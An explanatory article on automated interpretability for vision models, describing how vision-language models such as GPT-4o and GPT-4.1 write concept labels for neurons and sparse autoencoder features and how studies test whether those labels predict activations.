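# Labelling image sets with GPT-4 and other vision-language models in automated interpretability, and testing whether the labels are right

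## What a concept label claims, and how vision-language models came to write them

Automated interpretability uses one AI model to describe the internal parts of another. To describe a component of a network that processes images, researchers collect the images that activate it most strongly. They then ask a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text as input and answers in text) what the images have in common. The answer, usually a few words such as "splashes of water", becomes the component's concept label.

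A single vision model has thousands of such components, too many for people to inspect by hand, and written labels make them searchable. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), for example, used labels to find components that respond to human faces in networks trained on pictures with the faces blurred. Wrong labels make such a search unreliable, and they read as fluently as correct ones.

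### Units, activations and features

A vision model passes an image through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the ones it receives. A unit is one component that produces such a number, called the unit's activation for that image. In the simplest case the unit is a neuron. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image, the unit is a channel, which produces a grid of numbers, one for each region. Researchers keep the grid when they want to see where in the image the unit responded, and otherwise reduce it to one number, often the mean. The probing set is the images they run through the model to record activations. A common choice is part of ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.

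Some units respond to things that have nothing obvious in common. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* includes a unit that activates on dog faces and on cupcakes. Researchers call such units polysemantic, and they exist partly because ordinary training does not require a unit to stand for one thing. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *Network Dissection* using AlexNet, an early image classifier, which they had trained to recognise places. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of one layer, making each new unit a mixture of the old ones, and the number of distinct concepts they could match to units fell by 80%. Yet a network that undoes the rotation at the next step classifies every image exactly as before, so accuracy does not depend on each unit matching a single concept. The large drop also suggests that the original units were far from arbitrary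 mixtures, which is why labelling them is worth attempting.

Many recent studies label sparse autoencoder features instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from a large set of components, only a few of which are active at a time. Each component corresponds to a direction in the layer's activations, called a feature. A feature has an activation for every image, as a neuron does, so the same labelling procedure applies and "unit" can refer to either. Features tend to be easier to name than neurons, though not always. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025), a study of image generators, found that neurons were generally less interpretable than features, but several neurons had extremely high scores.

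### One unit taken through the pipeline

Suppose a researcher wants a label for unit 212 in a late layer of an image classifier. The unit and its numbers are invented, but the steps follow the account of current practice in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026).

She runs 50,000 photographs through the classifier and records the activation of unit 212 on each. Most values are near zero and a few hundred are high. She sets some photographs aside for testing. From the rest, she picks 15 that activate the unit strongly (the exemplars) and 15 that don't activate it (the negatives). Nearly all the exemplars show people under open umbrellas, and two show café parasols. She sends both groups to a vision-language model and asks what the exemplars contain that the negatives don't. The model returns "open umbrellas".

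So far the label is only a guess based on 30 pictures. To test it, she takes 200 of the photographs she had put aside, 100 on which the unit is active and 100 on which it is inactive. She asks a judge, a model or a person who can't see the activations, whether "open umbrellas" applies to each one. The judge answers yes for 70 of the active photographs and 5 of the inactive ones, so the label describes part of what activates the unit, but not all of it. Among the 30 active photographs without umbrellas, she finds parachutes and dome tents. "Ribbed canopies" may be the better label, and she can test it the same way on fresh photographs.

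The size of this test is realistic, since Meissen and colleagues use up to 100 active and 100 inactive images for each unit. Other researchers have the judge predict how strongly the unit activates, or they generate new images from the label and measure the unit's response.

### From fixed vocabularies to models that read the images

The earliest automatic method for labelling units in vision networks chose each label from a fixed set of concepts. Bau and colleagues assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they took the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5% and compared them with the regions marked for each concept. They measured the match by intersection over union, which is the area covered by both sets of regions divided by the area covered by either,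 summed over the data set. The concept with the highest value became the unit's label if the value exceeded 0.04. This is a low threshold, but Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds left the ranking of networks unchanged. The vocabulary is a more serious limitation, because a unit that responds to something missing from Broden scores badly however clear the concept is.

MILAN, the method introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, replaced the list with free text. Its developers took about 20,000 units from seven vision models and showed the 15 top exemplars of each, with the active regions marked, to three people, who described what the regions had in common. The resulting 60,000 descriptions served to train a captioning model. To label a new unit with exemplars E, MILAN looks for the description d with the highest value of

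log p(d | E) − λ log p(d),

where p(d | E) is the estimated probability that a person would describe these exemplars with d, p(d) is the probability that a person would write d for any unit at all, and λ is a weight, set to 0.2. Subtracting the second term penalises stock phrases that would suit almost anything. Labels as specific as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects" became possible, and they agreed with human descriptions better than those of Network Dissection did. On unfamiliar material the captioner slipped. It labelled brass instruments as noodle dishes, and for the unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes it left out the cupcakes.

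*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels units without human descriptions. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks that convert images and texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for a picture and a fitting caption. For each of the 20,000 most common English words, the method computes the similarity between the word and every image in the probing set. It then compares these similarities with the unit's activations on the same images, and the word that matches best becomes the label. Plain cosine similarity worked poorly for this comparison, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. The measure that worked much better concentrates on the images that activate it strongly. The method could label five layers of a standard classifier in four minutes, and in a check of 500 randomly chosen units, Oikarinen and Weng found the labels a good match for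 65.5% on average. But single-word labels can't express a relation between two things, such as grass with an animal nearby.

The idea of having a general-purpose model write the label came from work on text. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller and older language model. According to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 received passages on which a neuron was active, wrote a short explanation, and then used it to predict the neuron's activations on a passage. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons and reported that the vast majority scored poorly, that just over 1,000 reached a score of 0.8, and that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations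 than humans did. Despite these results, most pipelines for images are now also built around a model that writes a label and a second step that tests the label's predictions.

A text-only model cannot look at exemplars, so the first transfers to vision relied on captions. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) used the captioning model BLIP to describe each exemplar and GPT-3.5 Turbo to summarise what the captions shared. The summary therefore lost any detail the captions left out. GPT-4 with vision removed the captioning step because it could take the exemplars themselves as input. It powered MAIA, an agent that can also generate and edit images before choosing a label, according to *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025). *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (Hoang, Vu and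 Thai, 2024) also used a multimodal language model to propose open-ended labels, and checked each one by generating examples and counterexamples and recording the unit's response.

According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company told developers on June 6, 2024 that it would withdraw the vision preview of GPT-4, recommended GPT-4o as the replacement, and shut the preview down on December 6. By then, *One-Step is Enough* (2024), a study of features inside an image generator, had already used GPT-4o for labelling, giving it five unrelated images and nine images of increasing activation for each feature. Meissen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 as their main model and repeated part of the work with Qwen3-VL-8B, whose weights anyone can download. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) used Gemma4-12b both to write explanations and to predict activations from them. The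 model worked from captions of image patches, so some methods still convert images to text before labelling them.

This turnover makes published results harder to reproduce. Experiments on the GPT-4 vision preview can no longer be repeated through OpenAI's API. In October 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would also retire GPT-4.1 and the later versions of GPT-4o on January 14, 2027, and suggested GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. A finding about the quality of machine-written labels therefore holds for a particular model at a particular time, and has to be tested again before anyone relies on it for a newer model. Results from open-weight models such as Qwen3-VL are easier to reproduce because researchers can keep a copy of the model.

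### What it means for a label to be valid

Researchers who report that their labels are accurate may be making any of these claims:

- The label fits the exemplars, that is, it is true of the images that the labeller saw.
- The label predicts activations over all images. Meissen and colleagues call a label faithful in this sense if the images to which it applies have high activations, and vice versa.
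- The label is what a careful person would have written.

A label can fit a unit's exemplars and still predict its activations poorly. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* describes a unit in a scene-classification network that activates on patches of grass near animals but not on grass without them. If a labeller called this unit "grass", anyone who checked the label against the exemplars would approve it, because every exemplar region shows grass. The label would fail over the whole probing set because it also matches empty lawns, meadows and football pitches, which don't activate the unit.

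Most checks have been of this weaker kind. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues point out that earlier crowdsourced studies, including some of their own, showed raters the most strongly activating images and asked how well the label matched them. Such a study measures recall, the share of activating images that match the label. It doesn't measure precision, the share of matching images that activate the unit, so it would miss the problem with "grass", which has excellent recall but poor precision. It also leaves out images that activate the unit only weakly. The researchers propose instead to measure how closely the presence of the concept correlates with the unit's activation across all images in the probing set.

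Human labels are an imperfect standard for checking automatic ones. People who see only the exemplars can make the same mistake as the machine, and an annotator who looks at 15 pictures of cows in a field might well write "grass" too. People also disagree about wording. For one unit in AlexNet, Bau and colleagues' method returned "crosswalk" where a human annotator had written "horizontal lines", and it is not obvious which is better. When Bau and colleagues had a second group of raters judge human-written labels, the raters accepted 91% of them in the last convolutional layer but only 76% in the second convolutional layer. They accepted 71% and 56% of the automatic labels in the same two layers.

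Some units may have no good human label. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), 377 people tried to predict where in a new image a sparse autoencoder feature would activate, or to describe what it represented. They found features from four general-purpose vision models, including DINOv2 and CLIP, consistently harder than features from supervised classifiers of the same size. When people cannot say what a feature represents, a mismatch between a machine's label and a person's is weak evidence that the machine's label is wrong.

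For most purposes, a label should be right in the predictive sense. Someone searching a catalogue of labels does not have the exemplars at hand and wants to know how the unit will respond to new images. Agreement with people also matters, because a label that predicts well explains little if nobody understands it.

Even a label that predicts activations perfectly describes only which inputs excite the unit, not what the unit does to the model's output. OpenAI gave the example of a language-model neuron that activates on full stops, which might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or might add one to a count of sentences. Similarly, a unit that activates on grass near animals could raise a classifier's score for "pasture", lower its score for "golf course", or make hardly any difference. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations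 of neurons in GPT-2 XL by intervening on the neurons to see whether they carried the concept named in the explanation through to the model's behaviour. Even the most confident explanations had little to no causal efficacy.

To learn what a unit does, researchers have to change it and watch the output. In the MILAN work, researchers deleted units that MILAN had labelled as sensitive to text in images, and the classifier became more robust on pictures with misleading written words. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) covers methods that describe a language-model feature from its outputs. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) takes a similar approach to vision, using steering, which means deliberately changing a feature's activation, as an alternative to collecting top images.

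## Choosing the images and arranging them for the model

Most pipelines still start from collected images, and the labeller sees at most a few dozen of them. Whoever builds the pipeline has to decide how strongly the exemplars should activate the unit, how many to show, what to contrast them with, how to lay them out, and whether to mark the region where the unit responded. Researchers have mostly made these choices by habit. Meissen and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested the first four systematically and presented the results at an ICLR workshop in 2026.

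### The Microsoft Research experiments

The team used three sets of images. The faces came from SynthFace, a collection rendered from 3D models, so every face sits in roughly the same position. The tissue images were small patches of microscope slides from patients with head and neck cancer. The satellite images covered parts of ten European countries. For each set, the team trained a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of a vision model, using DINOv3 for faces and satellite images and UNI2, a model built for microscope slides, for tissue. They used only the single vector that summarises each whole image, so each feature had one activation per image and no map of where in the image it responded.

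GPT-4.1 wrote the labels and judged them on held-out images, and Qwen3-VL-8B repeated the labelling on the faces. In most conditions the labeller saw both exemplars and negatives. The scores below are detection F1, which measures how well the judge's yes-or-no answers match the feature's activity, and guessing scores 50%.

To estimate the noise, Meissen and colleagues repeated the scoring five times with different test images. They concluded that a difference is statistically significant if it exceeds 0.6 percentage points on faces, 0.9 on tissue or 0.5 on satellite images. These margins account only for the choice of test images. Choosing different exemplars could also change the label, so a gap of about one point between two settings is weaker evidence than it appears from these margins.

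### How strongly the exemplars should activate the unit

Researchers commonly show the model the images with the highest activations. Meissen and colleagues compared this with random draws from wider ranges. For each feature, they ranked the active images by activation, set a lower cut-off and drew images at random from those above it. A cut-off at the 10th percentile keeps nearly all the active images, while one at the 90th keeps only the strongest tenth.

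| Exemplars (detection F1, %) | Faces, GPT-4.1 | Faces, Qwen3-VL | Tissue, GPT-4.1 | Satellite, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the 10th percentile | 59.3 | 58.6 | 68.8 | 70.8 |
| Above the 30th | 60.7 | 61.2 | 68.9 | 70.9 |
| Above the 40th | 61.2 | 62.4 | 69.9 | 70.8 |
| Above the 50th | 62.0 | 64.0 | 69.5 | 71.2 |
| Above the 70th | 63.6 | 66.1 | 68.2 | 70.2 |
| Above the 80th | 65.0 | 66.0 | 68.3 | 69.7 |
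| Above the 90th | 64.9 | 66.4 | 68.3 | 67.9 |
| The very strongest images | 64.1 | 64.6 | 63.6 | 65.0 |
| Strongest images, filtered for similarity | 64.2 | 64.1 | 63.5 | 64.5 |

On faces, stronger exemplars generally gave better labels. On tissue and satellite images, scores peaked near the middle of the range of strength and then fell. Much of the drop came at the very top of the range. Labels for tissue features scored 68.3% when the exemplars were a random sample of the strongest tenth, but 63.6% when they were the strongest images.

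Meissen and colleagues explain this with a feature for hypochromasia, which means that tissue has taken up little stain. It may activate most strongly on empty slides, because a slide with no tissue has no stain at all. A labeller who saw only those slides might reasonably write "blank background", which would fit every exemplar but miss the pale tissue that the feature usually responds to. In real data, the images with the highest activations are often outliers.

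They also point to a loss of variety, because the strongest images tend to resemble one another, while the labeller needs exemplars that differ in everything except the concept. If a feature for open water peaked on twenty pictures of the same bay, the labeller couldn't tell whether it responds to water, that coastline or the light that day. The rendered faces include no empty slides or damaged pictures, which is probably why a strong activation there meant a clear example.

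In 2024, Hoang and colleagues narrowed the selection further for GPT-4 with vision. From the 50 images with the highest activations, they kept the 36 that were most alike according to CLIP, choosing the set whose two least similar images were as similar as possible. They did this because GPT-4 with vision tended to refuse to answer when the images had no obvious common theme, as happens with polysemantic units. But the filter discards the images that don't fit, so a unit that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes could end up with a label for only one of them.

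In the Microsoft comparison, this filter made little difference to the scores of the strongest images. On tissue and satellite images, it did worse than every random draw. Meissen and colleagues also showed the labeller negatives, but Hoang and colleagues did not, so the test did not exactly repeat the original method.

### How many images to show

More images gave better labels on all three collections. When Meissen and colleagues increased the number of images from one to 24, GPT-4.1's score rose from 48.2% to 60.9% on faces, from 64.3% to 68.1% on tissue and from 63.4% to 69.7% on satellite images. With one image, the labels for face features were no better than guesses. A picture of a person shows hair, clothing, an expression, a background and lighting, and a single example doesn't show which of them matters.

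Most of the improvement came from the first few images, with four bringing the scores to 57.0%, 66.8% and 68.2%. Going from eight to 24 added 1.6 points on faces and 1.0 on satellite images, but only 0.2 on tissue, which is within the noise. Eight images are therefore a sensible minimum, and a researcher with thousands of units to label and a limited budget loses little by using no more.

The benefit of extra images depends on where they come from. Meissen and colleagues drew from a fixed range of activations, so the twentieth image was as typical as the first. Going from the top 10 images to the top 30 and then the top 100 adds images with weaker activations each time. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on methods that pick a label from a list by comparing image and text embeddings. The paper's own method did best with about 30 to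 40 top images. SemanticLens, an older method that averages the image embeddings, lost 14% of its score on the classifier ResNet-50 when the number of images rose from 30 to 100. Neither experiment shows what happens when a vision-language model is given 100 images at once.

### What to contrast the exemplars with

Exemplars on their own leave the labeller to guess which of their shared properties matters. All the exemplars for a feature in the face collection show a human head, for instance, and so does every other image in the collection. Negatives rule out such answers. Meissen and colleagues compared five ways of choosing them:

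| Negatives (detection F1, %) | Faces, GPT-4.1 | Faces, Qwen3-VL | Tissue, GPT-4.1 | Satellite, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 52.9 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random low-activation images | 65.9 | 66.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Nearest neighbours by embedding | 59.7 | 59.0 | 63.4 | 61.8 |
| Nearest neighbours by feature activations | 58.6 | 58.7 | 64.1 | 61.7 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 67.2 | 64.7 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

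Adding random negatives improved the labels in every case, although the gain on tissue was only 0.6 points and could be chance. Negatives helped the smaller model, Qwen3-VL, most. Without negatives, its labels were barely better than guesses, and adding them raised the labels' score by 14 points, to the same level as GPT-4.1's.

#### Nearest neighbours

In principle a similar negative should be more informative than a random one. If two pictures differ only in that one person wears glasses, the label is obvious. To find such pairs, Meissen and colleagues took the embedding z of an exemplar and moved it along the direction v that represents the concept:

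z* = z + v · (a* − a(z)) / ‖v‖²,

where a(z) is the exemplar's activation and a* is the activation they wanted instead, chosen from the inactive range. The new embedding z* has activation a* and otherwise stays as close to the original as possible. They then searched the collection for the real image nearest to z*, comparing either the embeddings themselves or the activations of all the features.

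With GPT-4.1, these negatives did worse than no negatives on every collection. Meissen and colleagues infer that real images differing only in the target concept are rare. The nearest beardless match for a bearded man in a red hat may be a different man in a blue hat, which gives the labeller several differences to choose from. Another possible cause is that a* came from the upper part of the inactive range, so some of the retrieved images may have contained a faint version of the concept. This would mislead a labeller told that the concept was absent.

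#### Generated counterfactuals

When no matching real image exists, researchers can try to generate one. A counterfactual pair consists of two generated images that are meant to differ only in the concept. Meissen and colleagues used the equation above to move an embedding to a high activation and to a low one, then turned both results into images with a diffusion model that takes an embedding as input. They trained this model themselves for faces and satellite images, and used the publicly available PixCell-256 for tissue.

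On faces, this gave GPT-4.1 its best result, 67.2%, but on tissue and satellite images it was worse than showing no negatives. Meissen and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of concept. The generator can remove glasses or a hat without changing the rest of the face, and the label "eyeglasses" scored 98%. But "open water" can describe an entire satellite image, so the generator has to replace the water with something else, and it is unclear whether that should be forest, farmland or a town. The two images then differ in almost everything, so the labeller cannot isolate the concept.

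The method can work for concepts that affect the whole picture. "Nighttime outdoor lighting", for example, was among the best labels from counterfactual faces, at 95%. The person is still recognisable after the lighting changes, and that may matter more than how much of the picture changes.

Even on faces, the evidence for counterfactuals is weak. They scored 1.3 points higher than random negatives with GPT-4.1 but 2.2 points lower with Qwen3-VL. The face generator also took about three and a half days to train on four A100 GPUs, and its output was inexact. When the researchers passed generated faces back through DINOv3, the average cosine similarity to the intended embedding was 0.75 (1 is a perfect match), so properties other than the target may have changed too.

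Counterfactuals and random negatives seem to succeed on partly different features. Taking the better of the two labels for each face feature gave an average score of 72.1%. Some of that gain is luck, because Meissen and colleagues used the same scores to choose the better label and to report the result. A researcher who wanted to use both methods would have to choose the label on one set of images and score it on another.

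#### Similar negatives for everyday photographs

Bouanani and colleagues obtained better results with similar negatives on ordinary photographs. They describe a unit that responds to cartons. Because cats like to sit in cartons, many of the unit's exemplars show cats, and a labeller could easily write "cat". So for each exemplar, they looked for the most similar image, according to CLIP, among those that activate the unit less than average. Pictures of cats without cartons are likely matches, and they rule out "cat" as the label.

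The test covered 200 sparse autoencoder features from a CLIP model, using everyday photographs from the COCO collection and six open-weight labellers from the InternVL3 and InternVL3.5 families. Each labeller received nine exemplars in a three-by-three grid, with or without a second grid of nine similar negatives, and returned three labels of up to four words.

The labels became more specific when the model also saw the second grid. On average, 529 of 600 labels were distinct, compared with 390 when the model saw only exemplars. For one feature, the exemplars showed women in various settings and the negatives showed mostly men, and the labels described women instead of the activities in the pictures. Bouanani and colleagues checked the labels by correlating each feature's activations with the similarity between image and label, as estimated by SigLIP, a model of the same type as CLIP. With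 the second grid, the correlation rose significantly for five of the six labellers, and by over 18% for InternVL3-38B.

The two teams made different comparisons, so this result may not contradict Microsoft's. Bouanani and colleagues compared similar negatives with none, not with random ones, and random photographs might have helped their labellers just as much. They also searched for neighbours of the exemplar without first moving its embedding, and they picked the 200 features with the highest average activation, which may be easier to label than a full set. COCO contains more varied scenes than a collection of faces, so useful near-matches may be easier to find there. On present evidence, negatives of some kind are worth including, and random ones are the safer choice until someone compares random and similar negatives on everyday photographs.

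Bouanani and colleagues also used similar negatives at a later step, when a program picks the final label from a list of candidates. A standard program averages the CLIP embeddings of the exemplars and picks the text with the closest embedding. Theirs first removes from each exemplar what it shares with its negative:

v = φ(x⁺) − γ ⟨φ(x⁺), φ(x⁻)⟩ φ(x⁻).

Here φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻) are the embeddings of an exemplar and its negative, each scaled to length 1. The angle brackets measure how much the two overlap, and γ sets how much of that overlap to remove, from none at 0 to all at 1. For a feature whose top images nearly all showed a spider on a web, other methods chose "spider" or "garden spider", and images generated from those labels hardly activated the feature. With the overlap removed, the chosen label was "spider web". One of the feature's five strongest images showed a web with no spider.

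Subtraction can remove too much. For a feature that responds to elephants, the similar negatives were other animals in the same landscape. Subtracting everything they shared with the exemplars removed much of what makes an elephant an animal, and the resulting label was "elephant tree", a plant. At γ = 0.5 the label was "African elephant". Still, images generated from the full-subtraction labels activated the units 14% more strongly on average than images generated from SemanticLens labels.

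In the same experiments, Bouanani and colleagues added labels from InternVL3-14B to the list of candidates. Labels written from exemplars alone raised the score by an average of 8% across four models, and labels written with similar negatives raised it by 10%. Most of the benefit thus came from adding machine-written candidates, whether or not they were written with negatives.

### Grids or separate images

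Meissen and colleagues also compared four layouts. The first had one grid of exemplars and another of negatives. The second had a single grid, with exemplars in the top row and negatives in the bottom row. The third joined exemplars and negatives side by side in pairs, and the fourth used separate images that alternated between exemplar and negative.

With GPT-4.1, two grids scored 59.9% on faces and separate images scored 56.1%. Separate images did better on tissue (69.6% to 67.9%) and satellite images (71.1% to 69.4%). The researchers think this is because faces are aligned. The eyes and mouth are in the same place in every face, so a model can compare tiles position by position, whereas two satellite images have no corresponding parts. Qwen3-VL was more sensitive to layout, scoring 59.0% on faces with two grids and about 50%, no better than chance, with pairs or separate images.

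The wording of the prompt changed along with the layout. Only the prompt for separate images included an instruction to look for the most noticeable change between two images, as opposed to the prompts for grids. Some of the difference in results could come from that instruction.

Loss of detail is an unlikely explanation for the results on faces. GPT-4.1 shrinks any image larger than 2,048 by 768 pixels, and the largest grid in the study, eight tiles by three at 256 pixels each, is exactly that size. Larger photographs do lose detail in a grid. Hoang and colleagues combined 36 exemplars into one image to save money. In a square grid under the same limit, each exemplar would be 128 pixels wide and high, which is enough to recognise a dog but probably too little to read a street sign. Separate images or grids with fewer tiles are better for units that respond to text or fine texture.

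### Marking the active region

When a unit has an activation for each region of an image, researchers can show the labeller where the unit responded. *ConceptScope* (2025), which examines bias in image datasets, turns patch activations into coarse masks and has GPT-4o use them to describe the images that activate the unit most strongly. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) overlays heatmaps on the five images that activate each feature most strongly, so that readers can check whether the machine-generated description matches the part of the image the feature responded to.

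Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) compared labelling with and without such marks in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*. Their features come from models that answer questions about images, and some respond to spatial relations, such as one object facing another. For each feature, GPT-4o-mini received up to five top examples, each an image with its question, and wrote one sentence about them. In the other version, it also received heatmaps showing where the studied model's most relevant attention heads were attending. Attention heads are the parts of a model that move information between positions. The heatmaps typically raised F1 by about 0.2, or 20 points on the scale above, which is more than any effect of layout or negatives in the Microsoft study.

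Batra and colleagues describe these as early results. They report no margin of error and don't say how many features the figure is based on. Both the labeller and the judge saw the heatmaps, so the gain may reflect easier judging rather than better labels. If a heatmap highlights the gap between two chairs, a judge can say yes to "objects beside each other" without working out which objects are meant. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to score both sets of labels with a judge shown only plain images.

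Marking the active region can also mislead the labeller. For the unit that responds to grass only near animals, a mask that blacks out everything except the active region would hide the animals, and the labeller would write "grass". An outline or a transparent heatmap keeps the animals visible. Such a mark helps most when the active region is small and the scene is cluttered, because without it the labeller would describe the largest object in the picture.

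### What good settings achieve, and a reasonable default

In the main Microsoft experiments, with features from DINOv3 and UNI2, the best average was 67.2% on faces, 69.9% on tissue and 71.2% on satellite images. Features from four other vision models scored between 64.0% and 69.2% on faces, with SigLIP the highest. These averages are modest, since chance is 50%, and individual scores varied widely. On faces, "eyeglasses" and "wide-brimmed hats" reached 98%, while "neutral or negative facial expressions" scored 45%. For 281 of the 512 face features, neither random negatives nor counterfactuals produced a label that scored above 75%.

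A low score can mean that the label is wrong, that the feature has no single nameable meaning, or that the judge misread the images. GPT-4.1 judged all the labels, including its own, so an error it made in both labelling and judging would not lower the score. Judging its own labels does not appear to have raised their scores much, since Qwen3-VL's labels scored slightly higher when both models had random negatives. Labels for known face attributes scored 85%, so the judge and the pipeline are not the only things limiting the scores. The autoencoders may be partly responsible, because the one for faces had only 512 features, compared with 30,000 in the one that Bouanani and colleagues trained on COCO, and a small set of features may force unrelated concepts to share one.

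Combining the best settings also did not raise the scores further. Meissen and colleagues used the best options from their earlier tests when they compared ways of choosing negatives, yet the scores with random negatives, 68.4% on tissue and 69.6% on satellite images, were about 1.5 percentage points below the best scores in the test of activation ranges. Tuning each choice separately is therefore unlikely to be worth the effort.

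For a new collection, a reasonable default is to draw 16 to 24 exemplars at random from the upper half of the active images and add the same number of random inactive ones. The upper half was at or near the best range on tissue and satellite images, and three points below it on faces. Two grids are the safer layout for a first run. They scored less than two points below separate images where separate images were better, while separate images scored nearly four points below grids on faces with GPT-4.1 and more than eight below with Qwen3-VL. The labeller should see whole images. If the active regions are small, an outline or heatmap is worth trying on a few dozen units, with the marks hidden from the judge that scores the labels.

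Several signs suggest that this default suits the data poorly. If the strongest images are blank, damaged or nearly identical, the upper limit of the range should come down as well, because a random draw from the upper half still includes some of them. If many units receive the same label, or the judge often accepts images that leave the unit inactive, the labels are too broad, and similar negatives are worth trying. If the judge rejects many of the images that do activate the unit, the exemplars may come from too narrow a range, or the unit may respond to more than one thing. Drawing a second random set of exemplars helps distinguish these two explanations. If the range is too narrow, the second label will usually be much the same as the first. A unit that responds to several things may get "dog faces" the first time and "cupcakes" the next, and no single short label will describe it.

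## Getting the label: one request, captions first, or repeated experiments

Once the exemplars are ready, the cheapest way to get a label is to send them all to a vision-language model in a single request. Another way is to caption each image separately and give the captions to a language model. The most expensive is to let a model run its own experiments on the unit before choosing a label. All three methods can produce the same two or three words, so readers can't tell from the label how much testing went into it.

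### One request

The simplest procedure makes one request per unit. Batra and colleagues, for example, asked GPT-4o-mini to complete the sentence "this neuron activates for ...". They told it to be specific and not to hedge. This makes labels short and easy to search, but it also pushes the model to name something even when the examples have nothing in common, and the resulting label looks like any other.

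GPT-4 with vision was more likely to refuse in such cases, so Hoang and colleagues filtered their exemplars for similarity in 2024. Refusals at least show which units need a closer look. Some of the answers the model did give were useless. One was that the image "features a variety of objects in different settings". Adding worked examples to the prompt would have meant paying for more images with every request, so the researchers instead listed bad answers from early trials as answers to avoid, which helped somewhat.

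Hoang and colleagues then tested each label on images that the labeller had never seen:

1. A language model, LLaMA 2 13B, names a broader category for the label and five other members of that category. For "golden retriever", the category is "dog" and another member is "pembroke".
2. For each of the five, the language model writes two pairs of captions. One caption in each pair includes the labelled concept and the other includes the alternative.
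3. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL Turbo, makes five pictures from each caption, which gives 50 examples and 50 counterexamples.
4. The score is the share of all 2,500 pairings in which the example activates the unit more than the counterexample does:

s(c) = (1 / (|E| · |E′|)) · Σ Σ 1[f(x) > f(x′)],

where E and E′ are the examples and counterexamples, f is the unit's activation, and the sums run over every x in E and every x′ in E′. A label unrelated to the unit should score about 0.5.

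The closely related counterexamples make this a demanding test. Suppose a unit responds to golden retrievers and someone proposes the label "pembroke". Any dog probably activates the unit more than a car does, so "pembroke" would score well against cars, but it should fail against golden retrievers. The test's main weakness is the language model's choice of category. For "red sedans" it tended to give "cars" rather than sedans of a particular colour, and for "lines" it could give "rectangles" as an alternative, although rectangles are made of lines.

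The researchers also labelled the first 100 units in the final layer of ResNet-50, each of which corresponds to a known ImageNet class. They counted 99 of the labels as interpretable, compared with 11 for FALCON, an older method that picks words from a large collection of web captions. The count is generous because some labels are broader than the class. The units for great white sharks, tiger sharks and hammerheads were all labelled "sharks", and the unit for electric rays was labelled "spotted creatures". These labels fit the exemplars, but the request didn't specify how precise they should be.

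The unit for tench, a freshwater fish, received the label "people holding fish". The labeller may have made a mistake, or the label may be correct because the classifier relies on the angler as much as on the fish. More photographs of anglers with their catch wouldn't show which is true, but a picture of a tench in a pond might.

A single request to GPT-4 with vision clearly improved on earlier captioners when labelling a less familiar layer. Hoang and colleagues labelled 512 units near the end of a CLIP network. MILAN, an earlier captioner, had labelled 168 of them "text". GPT-4 often identified the particular word that activated the unit, or the subject the text came from, such as video games.

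#### Showing GPT-4o where the unit responded

Units inside a vision-language model are harder to label because they respond to words as well as to parts of images. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, studied 352,256 neurons in LLaVA 1.5 and used GPT-4o to label them. For text, they could list each word fragment with its activation, as Bills and colleagues had done for GPT-2. They couldn't do the same for image patches, because GPT-4o doesn't divide an image the way LLaVA does.

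They first tried to convert the patches into code numbers with VQ-GAN, an image-compression network, and to list each code with its activation. This failed because GPT-4o couldn't learn what the codes meant from so few examples. Drawing the activations onto the picture worked. A patch appears more transparent the more it activates the neuron, and the rest of the image is partly covered. For one neuron, the desk lamps showed through, and GPT-4o described the neuron as responding to a "concept related to lamps".

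GPT-4o could write such labels but couldn't locate objects precisely enough to predict the activation of each patch. Xu and colleagues used Grounded SAM 2 for the predictions, a program that outlines whatever a text names, and compared its outlines with the real activations. This suits labels that name objects, such as "lamps". A label such as "crowded scenes" or "objects facing left" gives the program little to outline, so the label could score badly even if it is right.

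### Captions first

Describe-and-Dissect, the method of Bai and colleagues, extends the caption-and-summarise procedure from the first section. Before captioning, it takes the images that activate the unit most strongly, crops out the regions that activate it, and adds these crops to the probing set. After captioning, GPT-3.5 Turbo proposes five candidate labels instead of one, and the method compares them by testing each on the unit.

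For the test, Stable Diffusion generates ten pictures from each candidate. The method runs all 50 through the vision model and ranks them by how strongly they activate the unit. Each candidate then receives the score

score(j) = (N − r(j)) · E(j),

where N is the number of candidates and r(j) is the candidate's place among them, from 1 for the one whose pictures ranked highest to 5 for the lowest. E(j) is the average similarity, according to CLIP, between the candidate's pictures and the exemplars. A candidate thus needs pictures that activate the unit and also look like the original images. Only the five highest-ranked pictures of each candidate count towards its place, so half of them can fail without hurting it.

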